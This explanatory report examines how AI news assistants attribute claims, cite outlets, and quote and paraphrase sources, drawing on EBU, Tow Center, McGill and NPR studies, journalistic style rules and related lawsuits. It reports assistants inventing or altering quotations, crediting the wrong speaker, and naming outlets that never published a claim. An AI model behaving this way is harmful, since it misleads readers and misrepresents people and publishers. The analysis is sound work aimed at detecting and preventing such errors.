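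The differences between companies are probably more informative than the totals. When two models answered the same question, the number of extra citations per extra page visited ranged from 0.19 to 0.45, so design choices evidently matter a lot. The study's questions covered every subject, from software to shopping, and it did not test whether the citations were accurate. It also tested the versions that developers reach through a programming interface, so the 92% for Gemini doesn't describe the product most people used. The consumer version lacked links in 42% of answers in the EBU study a few weeks later.

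Strauss and colleagues call the gap "exploitation" of the web, a term that fits only if every page in the log contributed something to the answer. They treat all logged pages as relevant because they expect the companies to have filtered out the rest, but a relevant page may still add nothing new. The assistant in the warehouse example read five articles and cited four, so its gap is one. The uncited article is B, a reprint that adds nothing to A. Leaving out C instead would produce the same gap, but it would hide the article in which the union official made the sprinkler claim.

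## Naming the speaker, the outlet and the original report

A sentence can credit the wrong party for a claim even when its citation leads to a page that supports the claim. The warehouse answer credits "several outlets" with a sprinkler claim that came from one union official. To attribute such a claim properly, an assistant has to trace it through the articles to whoever made it and then decide whom to name.

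### From the speaker to the assistant

Most news claims start with a speaker, the person or body that made the statement. A reporter hears it and an outlet publishes it. If the outlet is a news agency, its customers reprint the text, sometimes with additions and their own byline. Other outlets rewrite the story without speaking to anyone. An aggregator (a site that collects or summarises other people's articles) may pass it on again. The assistant then retrieves one or more of these versions.

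A site that only reprints an article adds no evidence that a statement in it is true or that the speaker made it. Some claims have no separate speaker because the outlet counted the bodies, obtained the inspection records or had a reporter at the scene, and in those cases the outlet is responsible for the fact.

### Choosing whom to name

An assistant can settle most cases by asking four things about the article it retrieved:

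1. Does the article attribute the claim to someone? If the claim is an opinion, or anyone could dispute it, the answer should name that speaker in the sentence, with a job or an interest that helps the reader judge it.
2. Did the outlet find this out for itself? Then the answer should name the outlet.
3. Does the credit line name an agency? Then the agency gets the credit, wherever the copy appeared.
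4. Did the article take the claim from another outlet? Then the assistant should open that outlet's article and link to it, or say that it has the claim at second hand.

If nobody would dispute the claim, a link to the original report is usually enough.

Naming the outlet instead of the speaker can make a newsroom look like a party to the dispute it covers. When the Swedish broadcaster SVT asked Gemini whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, Gemini answered that "critics, including SVT and other news sources" had argued that his reforms undermined democratic institutions. Other people had made that argument, and SVT's evaluator called the answer "deeply troubling", according to the EBU report. Gemini also credited the Belgian broadcaster VRT with financial economist Tom Simonts's view that there would have been no AI revolution without Nvidia.

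Scientific findings also need careful attribution. Copilot cited "an analysis by ZDFheute", the news service of the German broadcaster ZDF, for the claim that climate change had significantly increased the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles. The claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. The misattribution probably made the claim look weaker than it was, because a climate researcher is better placed to know than a news site.

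An assistant can also fail to name the speaker at all. Copilot told Czech Radio as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, but its source was an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* records that Perplexity, answering SVT about Ukraine and NATO, gave claims from opposing sides of the war without making clear which side had made each one.

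Rashkin and colleagues' test of support won't reliably catch these errors. A reader of the ZDF article might well accept "According to the article, climate change increased the fire risk", because the article contains that claim. Someone has to check separately who in the article made the claim.

The phrase "according to" can cause confusion because it can introduce either a speaker or an outlet. "Told", "found" and "first reported" are clearer. For example, "A union official told the national daily" shows that the official is the speaker and the daily is the outlet.

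The problem with news agency copy is mostly who gets credit. When RTBF, a Belgian broadcaster, asked about the Myanmar earthquake, Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" and cited RTBF articles that came almost entirely from news agencies. The articles had joint bylines such as "[RTBF] with AFP" (Agence France-Presse). RTBF's evaluator said that assistants often presented material from AFP or Belga, the Belgian agency, as RTBF's own reporting. Perplexity could have kept both names from the byline. Crediting only AFP would also be wrong, because an outsider can't tell who supplied which sentence of a story with a joint byline.

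If the agency's own version is open only to paying customers, the assistant can name the agency in the text and link to a reprint that readers can open.

For the warehouse fire, the procedure gives these results:

| Claim | Attribution in the text | Link |
|---|---|---|
| No sign so far that the fire was deliberate | "The fire chief said on Monday" | A, not the reprint in B |
| Sprinklers off since March | "A union official told the national daily" | C, not D |
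| Denial of the sprinkler claim | "The owner denies this" | E |
| Loss of $40 million | "An insurer estimates" | D |
| A warehouse burned on Monday | None needed | A |

D gets a link only for the insurer's estimate, which appears in none of the other articles.

### Outlets named without evidence

An assistant can also name an outlet that never published the claim. In the EBU study, 54% of Gemini's answers made a sourcing claim that was wrong or that nobody could verify. Gemini typically wrote something like "according to RTVE and other sources" and then linked to a different organisation or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers.

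Gemini introduced most of one answer to NPR, the American public radio network, as "drawing from NPR sources", but none of the 11 sources it supplied were from NPR. In another answer, it told the German broadcaster DW in which months DW had reported on particular tariffs, but cited an article from the American network CBS that didn't appear to cite DW.

The test always asked for the broadcaster's own sources, and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have complied in words only. If so, the 54% figure probably overstates how often Gemini did this with ordinary questions. The figure would still be a fair warning to anyone who asks an assistant for one outlet's coverage.

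A company could block many of these errors by letting the assistant name an outlet as a source only if it has retrieved a page that contains the claim and either comes from that outlet or credits it. Software can compare the outlets named in an answer with the addresses of the pages retrieved. This check would have flagged the NPR answer, but it wouldn't have helped SVT, because Gemini had found and linked to SVT's article.

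### Outlets linked but not named

*AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) documents the opposite problem, in which an assistant links to an outlet but doesn't name it. Bridgman and Owen ran two tests at McGill University on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. In the larger test, they turned the headlines of 2,267 Canadian news stories into questions and switched web search off. When a story fell within a model's training period, 74% of answers showed at least partial knowledge of it. Of those answers, 92% gave no source.

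That 92% is hard to count as a failure of attribution, because a model that answers from memory has no article to check and usually can't trace a fact to its source. An attribution such as "according to CBC" might well be a guess.

The smaller test is closer to how people get blended answers. Bridgman and Owen switched web search on and asked the models questions about 140 articles that seven Canadian outlets had published in February 2026. When the question only mentioned the topic, 52% of answers linked to a Canadian news site and 28% named a Canadian source in the text. The models named the outlet that had published the article behind the question in only 1% to 16% of answers.

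Answers often had a link or a named source but not both. Gemini linked to Canadian news sites in 69% of answers, more than any other model, but named a Canadian source in 2%. ChatGPT linked to them in 29% and named a Canadian source in 54%.

The researchers then made attribution as easy as they could. They named the outlet in the question and added "Please cite your sources."

| Model | Linked to a Canadian news site: topic question | Linked: outlet named and citations requested | Named the outlet: outlet named and citations requested |
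|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 66% | 64% | 97% |
| Gemini | 69% | 69% | 95% |
| ChatGPT | 29% | 59% | 86% |
| Grok | 45% | 91% | 74% |

Bridgman and Owen conclude that the technology for naming sources exists and that companies choose not to make it the default. They are probably right, but the 74% to 97% result is weak evidence for this. A question about "the Toronto Star's recent reporting" already names the outlet, and the scoring software checked whether that name appeared in the answer or the accompanying citation data, so a model could pass by repeating the question. Claude and Gemini named the outlet almost every time but linked to Canadian news no more often than before, which looks a little like Gemini's behaviour in the EBU study.

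The study used each company's cheaper model through a programming interface and did not cover Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results. Claude was also the researchers' main AI tool for running the study, but the linking and naming rates in the table came from fixed rules rather than a model's judgement.

In one of a few checks on the consumer products, Claude credited Toronto Life with facts from the Toronto Star's reporting on a cancelled condominium project at Cloverdale Mall. The Star has a paywall, and Toronto Life had a free secondhand account of the story.

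Wording that states the outlet's role can satisfy both the Canadian complaint and the European one, which seem to conflict. Bridgman and Owen want assistants to name the outlet in the text, where readers will see it, while broadcasters in the EBU study objected to seeing their names attached to other people's opinions. "Critics quoted by SVT" credits SVT without attributing the critics' opinions to it. This wording makes sentences longer, so for routine statements that many outlets carried, it seems reasonable to name the speaker in the text and identify the outlet only through the link.

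Which outlet gets the credit also depends on the AI product. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed more than 366,000 citations from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models. It found that 9% went to news sources, and that the outlets cited differed between the three companies' models.

### Reprints and copies

The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, shows how easily AI search tools cite a reprint instead of the original. Researchers at Columbia University's journalism school chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original in the first three results.

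The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 worst, with 94%. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts.

Some tools found the right article but cited a copy on another site. Perplexity had a partnership with the Texas Tribune, but its paid version cited syndicated copies (copies that another site republishes by agreement) for three of the Tribune's ten articles. The free version cited an unofficial copy for one. USA Today had blocked ChatGPT's crawler, the program that collects web pages, but ChatGPT cited a USA Today article on Yahoo News. A publisher could therefore lose credit whether it had a deal with the AI company or had blocked its crawler.

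The Tow Center's error rates are out of date because the companies have replaced the models. The Center also ran each query only once, and few people use an assistant to identify an excerpt. The copies are still on the web, however, and a search engine can still rank one above the original. Reprints usually have a credit line, and some have a tag in the page's code that gives the original address. An assistant can use either to find the original, but the credit line helps only if the software that cuts pages into passages keeps it with the text.

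When the assistant can't access the original article, "USA Today, republished by Yahoo News" is an accurate and short credit. Whether the assistant should use an article whose publisher has blocked the assistant is a separate question about permission.

### Counting independent sources

Reprints and rewrites also make a claim look better supported than it is. Reuters tells its journalists never to cite sources in the plural when they have only one. Writing "several outlets report" in the warehouse answer breaks the spirit of that rule.

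An assistant should list every article that makes a claim, trace each one back to the person, document or observation it relies on, and count those origins. The sprinkler claim appears in two articles but has one origin, as does the fire chief's remark, which appears in A and in B's reprint. Four articles give a death toll, but their figures come from three different bodies, and only the city says that four people died.

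Copies of a statement shouldn't count as separate confirmation. Suppose one official in ten would wrongly report a building's working sprinklers as off. If two officials each checked for themselves and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong one time in 100. But the chance of a mistake stays at one in ten when a hundred newspapers print one official's statement.

It also matters what each source independently confirms. If the business site had telephoned the union official itself, two outlets would have confirmed that the official made the claim, but only one person would be vouching for it. A second official might not help if both had read the same maintenance log. An inspection record or a worker who had seen the closed valve would be better evidence.

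An assistant often has to infer from clues that articles share an origin. These clues include identical quotations, long runs of the same wording, the same unusual mistake and phrases such as "first reported by". They are not conclusive, because two reporters at the same press conference can record the same quotation. When the origin is unclear, it is safer to count the articles as one source. Wrongly combining separate sources makes a claim look a little weaker than it is, whereas counting one source twice makes it look stronger, and readers have hardly any way to notice.

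### Unnamed sources and first reports

Second-hand material is harder to handle when the original speaker is anonymous. AP staff who want to use another outlet's anonymously sourced report must first try to get the information on the record or confirm it through AP's own sources. If AP uses the report, it must credit the outlet and include that outlet's description of the source.

Suppose the union official had asked for anonymity, and the national daily had written "a person with knowledge of the building's maintenance". An assistant following AP's rule would write that an unnamed person with knowledge of the building's maintenance told the national daily that the sprinklers had been off. "Sources say" would be wrong because it turns one person into several, drops the description and omits the national daily, the only organisation that knows who the person is.

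An assistant can copy the wording of AP's rule, but it can't do the checking that AP does first. It can search for someone who has confirmed the claim on the record, and if there is nobody, it has only the outlet's word. If the claim could seriously damage someone, leaving it out will often be closest to what AP would do. AP also accepts information from its own unnamed sources, but not opinion or speculation. This rule is easier for an assistant to apply because it only requires reading.

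AP also credits the outlet that broke a story, even after confirming the story itself. If a fire inspector later told the agency behind E that the sprinklers had been off, the inspector would become the better source for the claim, but the national daily would still deserve a mention for reporting it first.

An assistant needs evidence to say that an outlet reported a story "first." The earliest of five retrieved articles may not be the earliest published, and many sites change the time on a story when they update it. Unless an article says who broke the news, the assistant should write only that the daily "reported on Monday evening."

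Aggregators and reference sites make it harder to credit the original report. Several broadcasters in the EBU study objected to citations of Reddit, where users' comments sit beside summaries of news articles, and suggested that assistants link to the articles directly. CBC made a similar point about Wikipedia, which often draws on news organisations, sometimes without clear attribution.

### When a name reveals too little

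Even a correct name may not tell readers what a source stands to gain. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* notes that, in an answer about Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes, Perplexity quoted a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance and described him as a "commentator". Outlets may also need a description. According to Czech Radio, ChatGPT and Copilot both cited prvnizpravy.cz, a site that Czech army intelligence had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. Few readers outside the Czech Republic would recognise the site.

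Some sites choose misleading names. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audited 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots and published the results on September 25, 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 81 of the answers (48.2%) cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local news outlet. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes two news researchers who wrote in Politico magazine that voters were getting partisan talking points "in the guise of neutral news summaries".

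NewsGuard sells reliability labels, so it has a commercial motive. That doesn't make its count wrong, but readers should know about it. The rate probably also depends on which races NewsGuard asked about, because a chatbot has fewer ordinary articles to draw on when local papers barely cover a race.

NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes one such citation. Less than two weeks before the November elections, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. At the top of its answer, ChatGPT credited the Democrat Sean McCann with the "most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon's code describes the site as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 stories it had published were about McCann.

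The Beacon is one of ten sites that each promote one Democrat in a competitive House race. They belong to a group of 37 sites that the security firm VisionHeight identified. NPR couldn't find out who runs them. The Democratic Party's House campaign committee denied involvement, and McCann did not respond.

ChatGPT followed part of the procedure above by linking to the site that made the claim, but it didn't describe the site. It couldn't have named the Beacon's backers, but it could have looked at the site's other pages and written "a website that has published only articles about McCann and does not say who runs it". McCann's own campaign site, if it sets out the plan, would have been a better source for what he proposes, because readers know what a campaign site is for. Gemini's answer to RTBF about Vladimir Putin's presidency relied on two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy.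 These sources were partisan and left out important context, but here too readers could at least tell from the names whose views they were getting.

Chatbots are not clearly worse than search engines at choosing sources. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test run with NewsGuard, chatbots failed less often than search results, and both cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates. NPR counted a chatbot answer as a failure if it repeated a false story as true or left a false premise unchallenged, and a search as a failure if the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. The two tasks aren't quite the same, and search users can see more of a source. Someone who clicks through to the Kalamazoo Beacon may notice that every headline is about one man, while someone who reads a blended answer sees only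 the outlet's name.

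## Quoting and paraphrasing accurately

An answer must name the right speaker and accurately report what they said. Readers expect a quotation to give the speaker's exact words, but a paraphrase only has to keep the meaning. Quotations are easier to check because their wording should match the source exactly.

### What AP and Reuters allow

AP staff do not alter quotations, even to correct grammar or a misused word. If a quotation is ungrammatical or unclear, the reporter may paraphrase it, but the paraphrase must be "completely true to the original quote". If the quotation is too unclear to paraphrase accurately, the reporter leaves it out. Ellipses should be rare and must not change the meaning. When relevant, the story should also mention the setting, such as a press conference or a hallway conversation, and any smile or gesture that affected the meaning.

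The April 2008 edition of Reuters' *Handbook of Journalism* calls quotes "sacrosanct" but allows slightly more editing than the AP does. Reporters may delete a redundant word or clause if the sense stays the same. Correcting a grammatical error "may be valid", but rewording a whole phrase is not. If a witness said, "We was, we was all running for the door," an AP reporter would print the quote as spoken or paraphrase it. Under the 2008 rule, a Reuters reporter could have dropped the repeated words and perhaps changed "was" to "were".

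AP's version suits an AI assistant better. A reporter who heard the speaker can judge better than an assistant whether a word is redundant. The reporter may also have tidied the quotation already, so an assistant that tidies it again moves it further from what the speaker said.

AP and Reuters both want faithful translations, and AP sometimes notes which language the speaker used. Reuters prefers an idiomatic translation that keeps the tone of the original, and warns against translating a quotation back into the speaker's own language. If a French politician gives an interview to an American newspaper, a translation back into French will almost certainly be wrong. Reuters recommends fewer quotes and more reported speech in these cases.

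An assistant probably has to deal with translated quotations more often than a reporter does, because it may answer in French from articles in English. If a politician spoke in French and the articles translated the remarks into English, the assistant can easily produce a fluent French quotation that the politician never said. It should quote the original words if a French outlet has them, and otherwise use reported speech.

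### Masson v. New Yorker

The main U.S. court decision on altered quotations is the Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued the journalist Janet Malcolm for libel over an article that presented many passages as his words. Six passages were in dispute, and none of the six appeared in the same form in more than 40 hours of taped interviews.

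In one passage Masson compared himself to "an intellectual gigolo", whom people enjoy in private but don't take out in public. On tape he had said that two senior figures in psychoanalysis liked him when he was alone with them, but that he was too junior for them to "be caught dead with me". Malcolm said she took notes of other conversations that she didn't record. Masson denied this.

The Court held that deliberately altering a quotation counts as knowing falsehood only if it results in "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". It rejected Masson's argument that any knowing change beyond correcting grammar or syntax is enough. Reporters who work from notes have to reconstruct what people said, and even those with a recording must add punctuation and edit rambling remarks.

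The Court also rejected a more lenient test that would have protected an altered quotation if it was a "rational interpretation" of the speaker's words. Quotation marks indicate that readers are getting the speaker's statement, not the writer's interpretation of it. Five of the six passages differed enough in meaning for a jury to consider them. The jury in a second trial found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but did not find the recklessness required for libel, according to Middle Tennessee State University's reference page *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*.

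The decision concerns libel of public figures, so it sets a legal minimum, not an editorial standard. Its reasons for leniency also apply poorly to an AI assistant, which isn't turning speech into print or working from hurried notes. The assistant can copy the printed quotation from the article, so there is little excuse for even a harmless change. It is unclear how courts would apply a test about a writer's knowledge or recklessness to a language model.

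The material-change test is still useful for ranking errors by seriousness. Under the Court's reasoning, a change of tone can be material because a false quotation can injure someone through its manner of expression alone. The Court's example was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a journalist had invented the remark, the harm to Lennon's reputation would not have depended on whether the claim was true.

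### Quotation errors in the EBU study

The broadcasters rated 2,709 answers, of which 1,053 contained a direct quotation. The EBU reports that 12% of the answers with quotations had significant problems with quotation accuracy. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot. These figures imply a combined rate of roughly 10% for ChatGPT and Perplexity.

Copilot also quoted least often, in 28% of its answers, compared with 46% for Perplexity. This doesn't fully explain its low error rate, because error rates were calculated only for answers with quotations. But an assistant that quotes less often may also use fewer quotations in each answer, which gives it fewer chances to make an error. Across all answers, with or without quotations, the overall error rate in mid-2025 was about 5%.

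The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* defines a good quotation as the exact words a person said, in the same order. It lists four ways to fail: inventing a quotation, altering one, naming the wrong speaker or describing the speaker misleadingly, and not marking quoted words as a quotation.

#### The Birmingham bin strike

One Perplexity answer contained two of these failures. The BBC had asked why refuse workers in Birmingham, England, went on strike. Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity gave a statement by Sharon Graham, general secretary of the Unite union, and linked to a BBC article that contained a different version of it.

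| Graham's words in the BBC article | Perplexity's version |
|---|---|
| "can't afford to have" | "cannot withstand" |
| "savage pay cuts" | "drastic pay reductions" |
| "with no mitigation" | "without any compensation" |

Perplexity kept the £8,000 figure and the general sense, but in effect it put quotation marks around a paraphrase. "Savage" is more combative than "drastic". Mitigation could mean phasing in the cuts or offering other jobs, whereas compensation suggests money. A court might well find no material change, but an AP editor would have to treat the altered quotation as an error.

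The other two quotations appear to be invented. Perplexity quoted the union as calling the pay proposals an "assault on wages and working conditions" and a city council spokesperson as saying that the council had "taken measures to support" affected employees. The BBC could not find either statement in the cited articles or anywhere else. Both sound like something a union or a council would say, so a reader has no reason to doubt them. The council quotation is more serious than the altered one because it also contains a factual claim that the cited articles don't support, that the council had helped its workers.

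Changing a few words in a quotation can change its meaning. When the German broadcaster ZDF asked whether Türkiye was in the EU, Perplexity gave a quotation that ended by saying the membership criteria "remain unmet". In ZDF's article, the European Parliament had said that the criteria "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity's version turned a refusal to negotiate into a judgment of Türkiye's progress. It also left out the Parliament's name.

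#### The right words from the wrong person

Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economic affairs minister, called her country's minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair". When the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked ChatGPT about the deal, it attributed the quote to President Volodymyr Zelensky, although the article it cited named the correct speaker. The error matters because a president's endorsement carries more weight than a minister's, and a reader who searched the article for the phrase would find it and might not check who said it.

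#### Trudeau's "stupid trade war"

In an answer to Radio-Canada, ChatGPT wrote that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had described American trade measures as a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Radio-Canada's evaluator said the mistake probably came from several outlets' reports that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war.

The outlets followed the rules because they put only one word inside the quotation marks. They had condensed Trudeau's sentence and added "trade war" themselves. A model can turn their shorthand into a false quotation just by moving the closing quotation mark two words to the right.

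This error is more likely when a model blends several articles than when it works from one and has only one version to copy. If many outlets use the same shorthand, the retrieved passages may contain "stupid" next to "trade war" many times but Trudeau's full sentence only once, or not at all, because outlets tend to put the short version in the headline or first paragraph and the full quotation further down, in a part that the software may have cut. The model is most likely to write the version repeated most often, even though it is the least exact.

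### Checking a quotation

An assistant, or a separate program, can check each quotation before the user sees the answer:

1. Find everything that the answer presents as someone's exact words, including items under headings such as "Key Quotes". Pair each quotation with its speaker and the cited article.
2. Remove harmless differences between the answer and the article, using a short written list. The list can cover curly and straight quotation marks, line breaks, extra spaces, types of dash, a capital letter at the start and a comma or full stop at the end. Every other difference counts.
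3. Search the article for the same words in the same order. They must be inside quotation marks there, or in a transcript, because otherwise they may be the reporter's own.
4. If the quotation has an ellipsis, match each part separately. Confirm that the parts come from one statement, in that order, and read what the ellipsis replaced.
5. Compare the speaker in the answer with the speaker in the article.
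6. Read the sentences around the quotation, including any question that the speaker was answering.
7. If the article is in another language, label the quotation as a translation, and don't translate it back into the language that the speaker used.
8. If the match fails, restore the article's wording, or remove the quotation marks and paraphrase. If the article doesn't support the paraphrase either, delete the statement.

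Software can do the matching in steps 2 and 3 with little computation, but a person or another model has to do the reading in steps 5 and 6. Step 3's requirement that the words be inside quotation marks would have caught "stupid trade war", which a plain text search could have found in several articles. The last step distinguishes between the two kinds of error in the Birmingham answer. Without quotation marks, Graham's statement would be a tolerable paraphrase, but the council's would still be an invented fact.

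The list of harmless differences should be short because programs are bad at telling a trivial correction from a real change. In the satirical Radio France segment that Gemini treated as fact, the presenter said "c'était pas un coucou nazi" ("it wasn't a Nazi hello"). Gemini put the sentence into the present tense, restored the "ne" that French speakers often drop, and added "non, non" at the end. A checker that ignored grammar corrections would accept the "ne" and might also accept the change of tense.

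Masson's case shows why the checker should read what a writer has left out. In Malcolm's article, Masson recalled Kurt Eissler, the head of the archives, telling him that silence was "the honorable thing to do", then commented, "Well, he had the wrong man." On the tape, between those two remarks, Masson also recalled Eissler suggesting that the archives might take Masson back in a few years if he kept quiet. Malcolm removed that passage without marking the cut, and Masson argued that his comment had nothing to do with honour.

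The warehouse fire offers a smaller case. In article A, the chief says, "We have no sign so far that this was deliberate." An answer could quote him as saying "We have no sign … that this was deliberate", and both parts would match the article. But the missing words, "so far", limit the statement to what he knew at noon on the first day. They aren't redundant, so cutting them would break the Reuters rule as well as AP's.

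A company could prevent altered quotations by having ordinary software copy them from the article. The model would only mark where each quotation begins and ends. The word matching would then be unnecessary, but somebody would still have to check the speaker, the context and any cuts.

### What a match does not show

The Supreme Court noted in *Masson* that an exact quotation can distort meaning when a writer takes it out of context. If the warehouse answer quoted the chief fully and exactly on Tuesday night but left out that he spoke on Monday, readers would think he had just said it. A quotation can also mislead if it leaves out that the speaker was joking or summarising an opponent's view. Reuters therefore tells its journalists to choose quotes that represent what the speaker is saying, and a text search cannot establish whether a quote does so.

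Very short quotations match source text too easily. The word "fair" appears in many articles, so finding it in one shows almost nothing about who used it or what it described. A one-word quotation therefore has to be checked the same way as a paraphrase, by reading the source passage.

Matching a quotation to the article also can't reveal a mistake in the article itself. If the national daily misheard the union official in the warehouse example, an assistant that copied the quotation perfectly would repeat the mistake. The Court observed that The New Yorker seemed at the time to have a reputation for scrupulous accuracy, so Malcolm's readers had good reason to trust her quotations, and only the tapes called them into question.

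Outlets often print slightly different versions of the same remark, and an assistant that combines several articles is more likely to notice than one that uses a single article. It should use a recording or official transcript if one is available, and otherwise paraphrase what the versions have in common.

### How paraphrases drift

A paraphrase words things differently from its source, so a checker can't look for an exact match and has to decide whether the differences matter. The first row of this table comes from the warehouse example. The others are real errors that the EBU or the toolkit documented.

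| What changed | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The fire chief had "no sign so far" that the fire was deliberate | He "ruled out arson" |
| The quality at issue | A politician lacks "preparation" | He lacks "experience" |
| Place | Seven bird flu cases in the UK | Seven in the UK and Europe |
| Legal status | Czech law doesn't regulate surrogacy | Czech law prohibits it |
| Who breaks the law | People who sell or supply disposable vapes | People who buy them |
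| Order of events | Police began a new investigation during an appeal | They reopened it after the appeal succeeded |

Dropping a hedge is probably the easiest of these errors to make, because a summary has to be shorter than its source and the hedge looks expendable. In the warehouse answer, the assistant drops "so far", which makes a provisional remark final. It then treats a lack of evidence for arson as a finding that there was no arson. To be accurate, the answer needs the several extra words in "The fire chief said on Monday that there was no sign so far of arson".

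"Preparation" and "experience" are easy to confuse in a paraphrase. When the Spanish broadcaster RTVE asked ChatGPT about the French politician Marine Le Pen, the answer mentioned Jordan Bardella, her successor as leader of the National Rally party, as a possible presidential candidate and said he lacked experience. RTVE's evaluator noted that the source suggested a lack of preparation and called the difference "a very relevant nuance". A person can spend years in politics and still be unprepared for the presidency. Software that compares texts by meaning would probably rate the two words as similar and accept the sentence.

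Changes of scope and time can be unfair to people the answer doesn't quote. The last row concerns Peter Sullivan, a British man who spent more than 38 years in prison before a court quashed his murder conviction. ChatGPT told the BBC that Merseyside Police reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but the cited article made clear that they had started while the appeal was under way. The BBC's evaluator called this "materially unfair to Merseyside Police" and expected it to lead to an editorial complaint.

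Reporting verbs can also change a claim. "Said" is neutral, but "revealed" implies that the statement is true, "claimed" casts doubt on it, and "admitted" suggests guilt. If the warehouse answer used "revealed" for the union official's statement that the sprinklers were off, it would favor his account over the owner's. "Denies" is right for the owner only because he contradicted the claim, and it would be wrong if he had merely declined to comment. Reuters similarly warns about nouns such as "flood", which may describe a fairly small number of immigrants.

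A checker can compare an important paraphrase with its source on who is speaking, what they are talking about, how sure they are, how many people or places the claim covers, and when. This is slower than matching strings, but it would have caught every error in the table. When the point depends on the exact word, the assistant can quote it. For example, "lacks 'preparation'", with the critic's name, is accurate and short.

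#### Copying without quotation marks

A paraphrase can also stay too close to its source. When NPR asked Perplexity why Zelensky doesn't wear suits, the answer didn't use quotation marks to separate direct quotes from paraphrases. NPR's evaluator called this misleading and said people could consider it plagiarism. AP requires its writers to use their own language and phrasing, so near-verbatim text needs either quotation marks or a proper rewrite.

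American copyright law also supports paraphrasing. Judge McMahon (2025), in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, considered a suit by 14 publishers, including The Atlantic and the Toronto Star, against the AI company Cohere. She wrote that Cohere was plainly entitled to republish the facts in the publishers' articles. Under an earlier appeals court ruling, a writer does not infringe by reporting facts "in a different arrangement, with a different sentence structure and different phrasing".

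The publishers submitted 75 outputs from Cohere's Command models, alleging that 50 included verbatim copies and the other 25 mixed copying with close paraphrase. One output allegedly reproduced eight of the ten paragraphs of a New Yorker article with very minor changes. Cohere argued that copying about a fifth of an article is generally acceptable, but Judge McMahon refused to decide by word count and let the claim over summaries go ahead. At that stage, she had to assume the publishers' allegations were true.

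An assistant therefore has to keep a source's meaning while changing its expression. Swapping each word for a synonym does this poorly because it keeps the structure and shifts the meaning, as Graham's altered quotation shows. A better way is to keep the numbers, hedges and technical terms but change the selection and order of the facts. This should be easier in blended answers than in summaries of a single article, since blended answers usually take only a few facts from each source.

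### Lawsuits over text that publishers did not write

Someone misquoted by an assistant may be able to sue for libel. A news outlet whose name appeared on invented text has also tried using trademark law, which bars sellers from misleading buyers about who made a product.

McMahon's decision of November 2025 let such claims go forward. The publishers alleged that when users asked Command for a particular article with web retrieval switched off, it often invented the whole text and presented it under the publisher's name. Cohere replied that it used the names only to identify the articles users had requested. McMahon was not persuaded, and agreed with the publishers that, by the same logic, any company could use Chanel's name for handbags Chanel hadn't made. She left the final decision on this defence for later. The claims concern answers written without retrieved articles, so they don't directly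 cover a blended answer with one false quotation.

*Dow Jones v. Perplexity* is closer to that situation. The publishers of The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post sued Perplexity in October 2024, alleging that it reproduced the first 139 words of a Post article and then added five invented paragraphs. They also allege that when a user asked for key quotes from a Journal article, only one phrase in the reply matched the article.

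The court's orders in 2025 and 2026 dealt with procedure and evidence. In August 2025, Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction or to move it to California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can’t Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025). In March 2026, the publishers failed to obtain documents about how Perplexity measures its product's performance, according to Law360's case page, *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Moreno's *Dow Jones Wins Order For More Months Of Perplexity AI Logs* (2026) reports that they won seven more months of user-activity logs in April. None of these orders decided whether the alleged false quotations broke the law.

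The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune have brought similar suits against Perplexity. Law360's *NYT, Chicago Tribune Sue Perplexity Over 'Verbatim' Outputs* reports that the Tribune accuses Perplexity of attributing hallucinated text to the newspaper. Perplexity responds that merely citing a source doesn't suggest an affiliation with it, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat*. That seems a good defence of accurate citations, which publishers generally want, but it is weaker for invented text, because the source never published it. Moreno's (2026) *NYT, Tribune Say Perplexity Can't Fault Users For Bot Outputs* reports that the two newspapers asked the judge in May 2026 to reject Perplexity's attempt to narrow their copyright and trademark claims. They argued that Perplexity cannot blame users for the outputs of a system it built.

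## Combining reports that conflict or have been overtaken

An assistant can quote and paraphrase every article accurately and still write a misleading answer, because the articles often disagree. *GlobeSumm* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2024) collected 4,687 news articles in 26 languages about 370 events, and asked three people to compare 50 pairs of articles on the same event. Each person found between 39 and 45 conflicts, nearly one per pair. GPT-4 found about twice as many, including real ones the people had missed.

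Articles disagree for four main reasons, and each reason calls for a different kind of attribution. The flood and hurricane examples below come from Ye and colleagues, and the Putin example comes from the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*. The rally example comes from BBC newsroom guidance that became an exhibit at the Leveson Inquiry into the British press.

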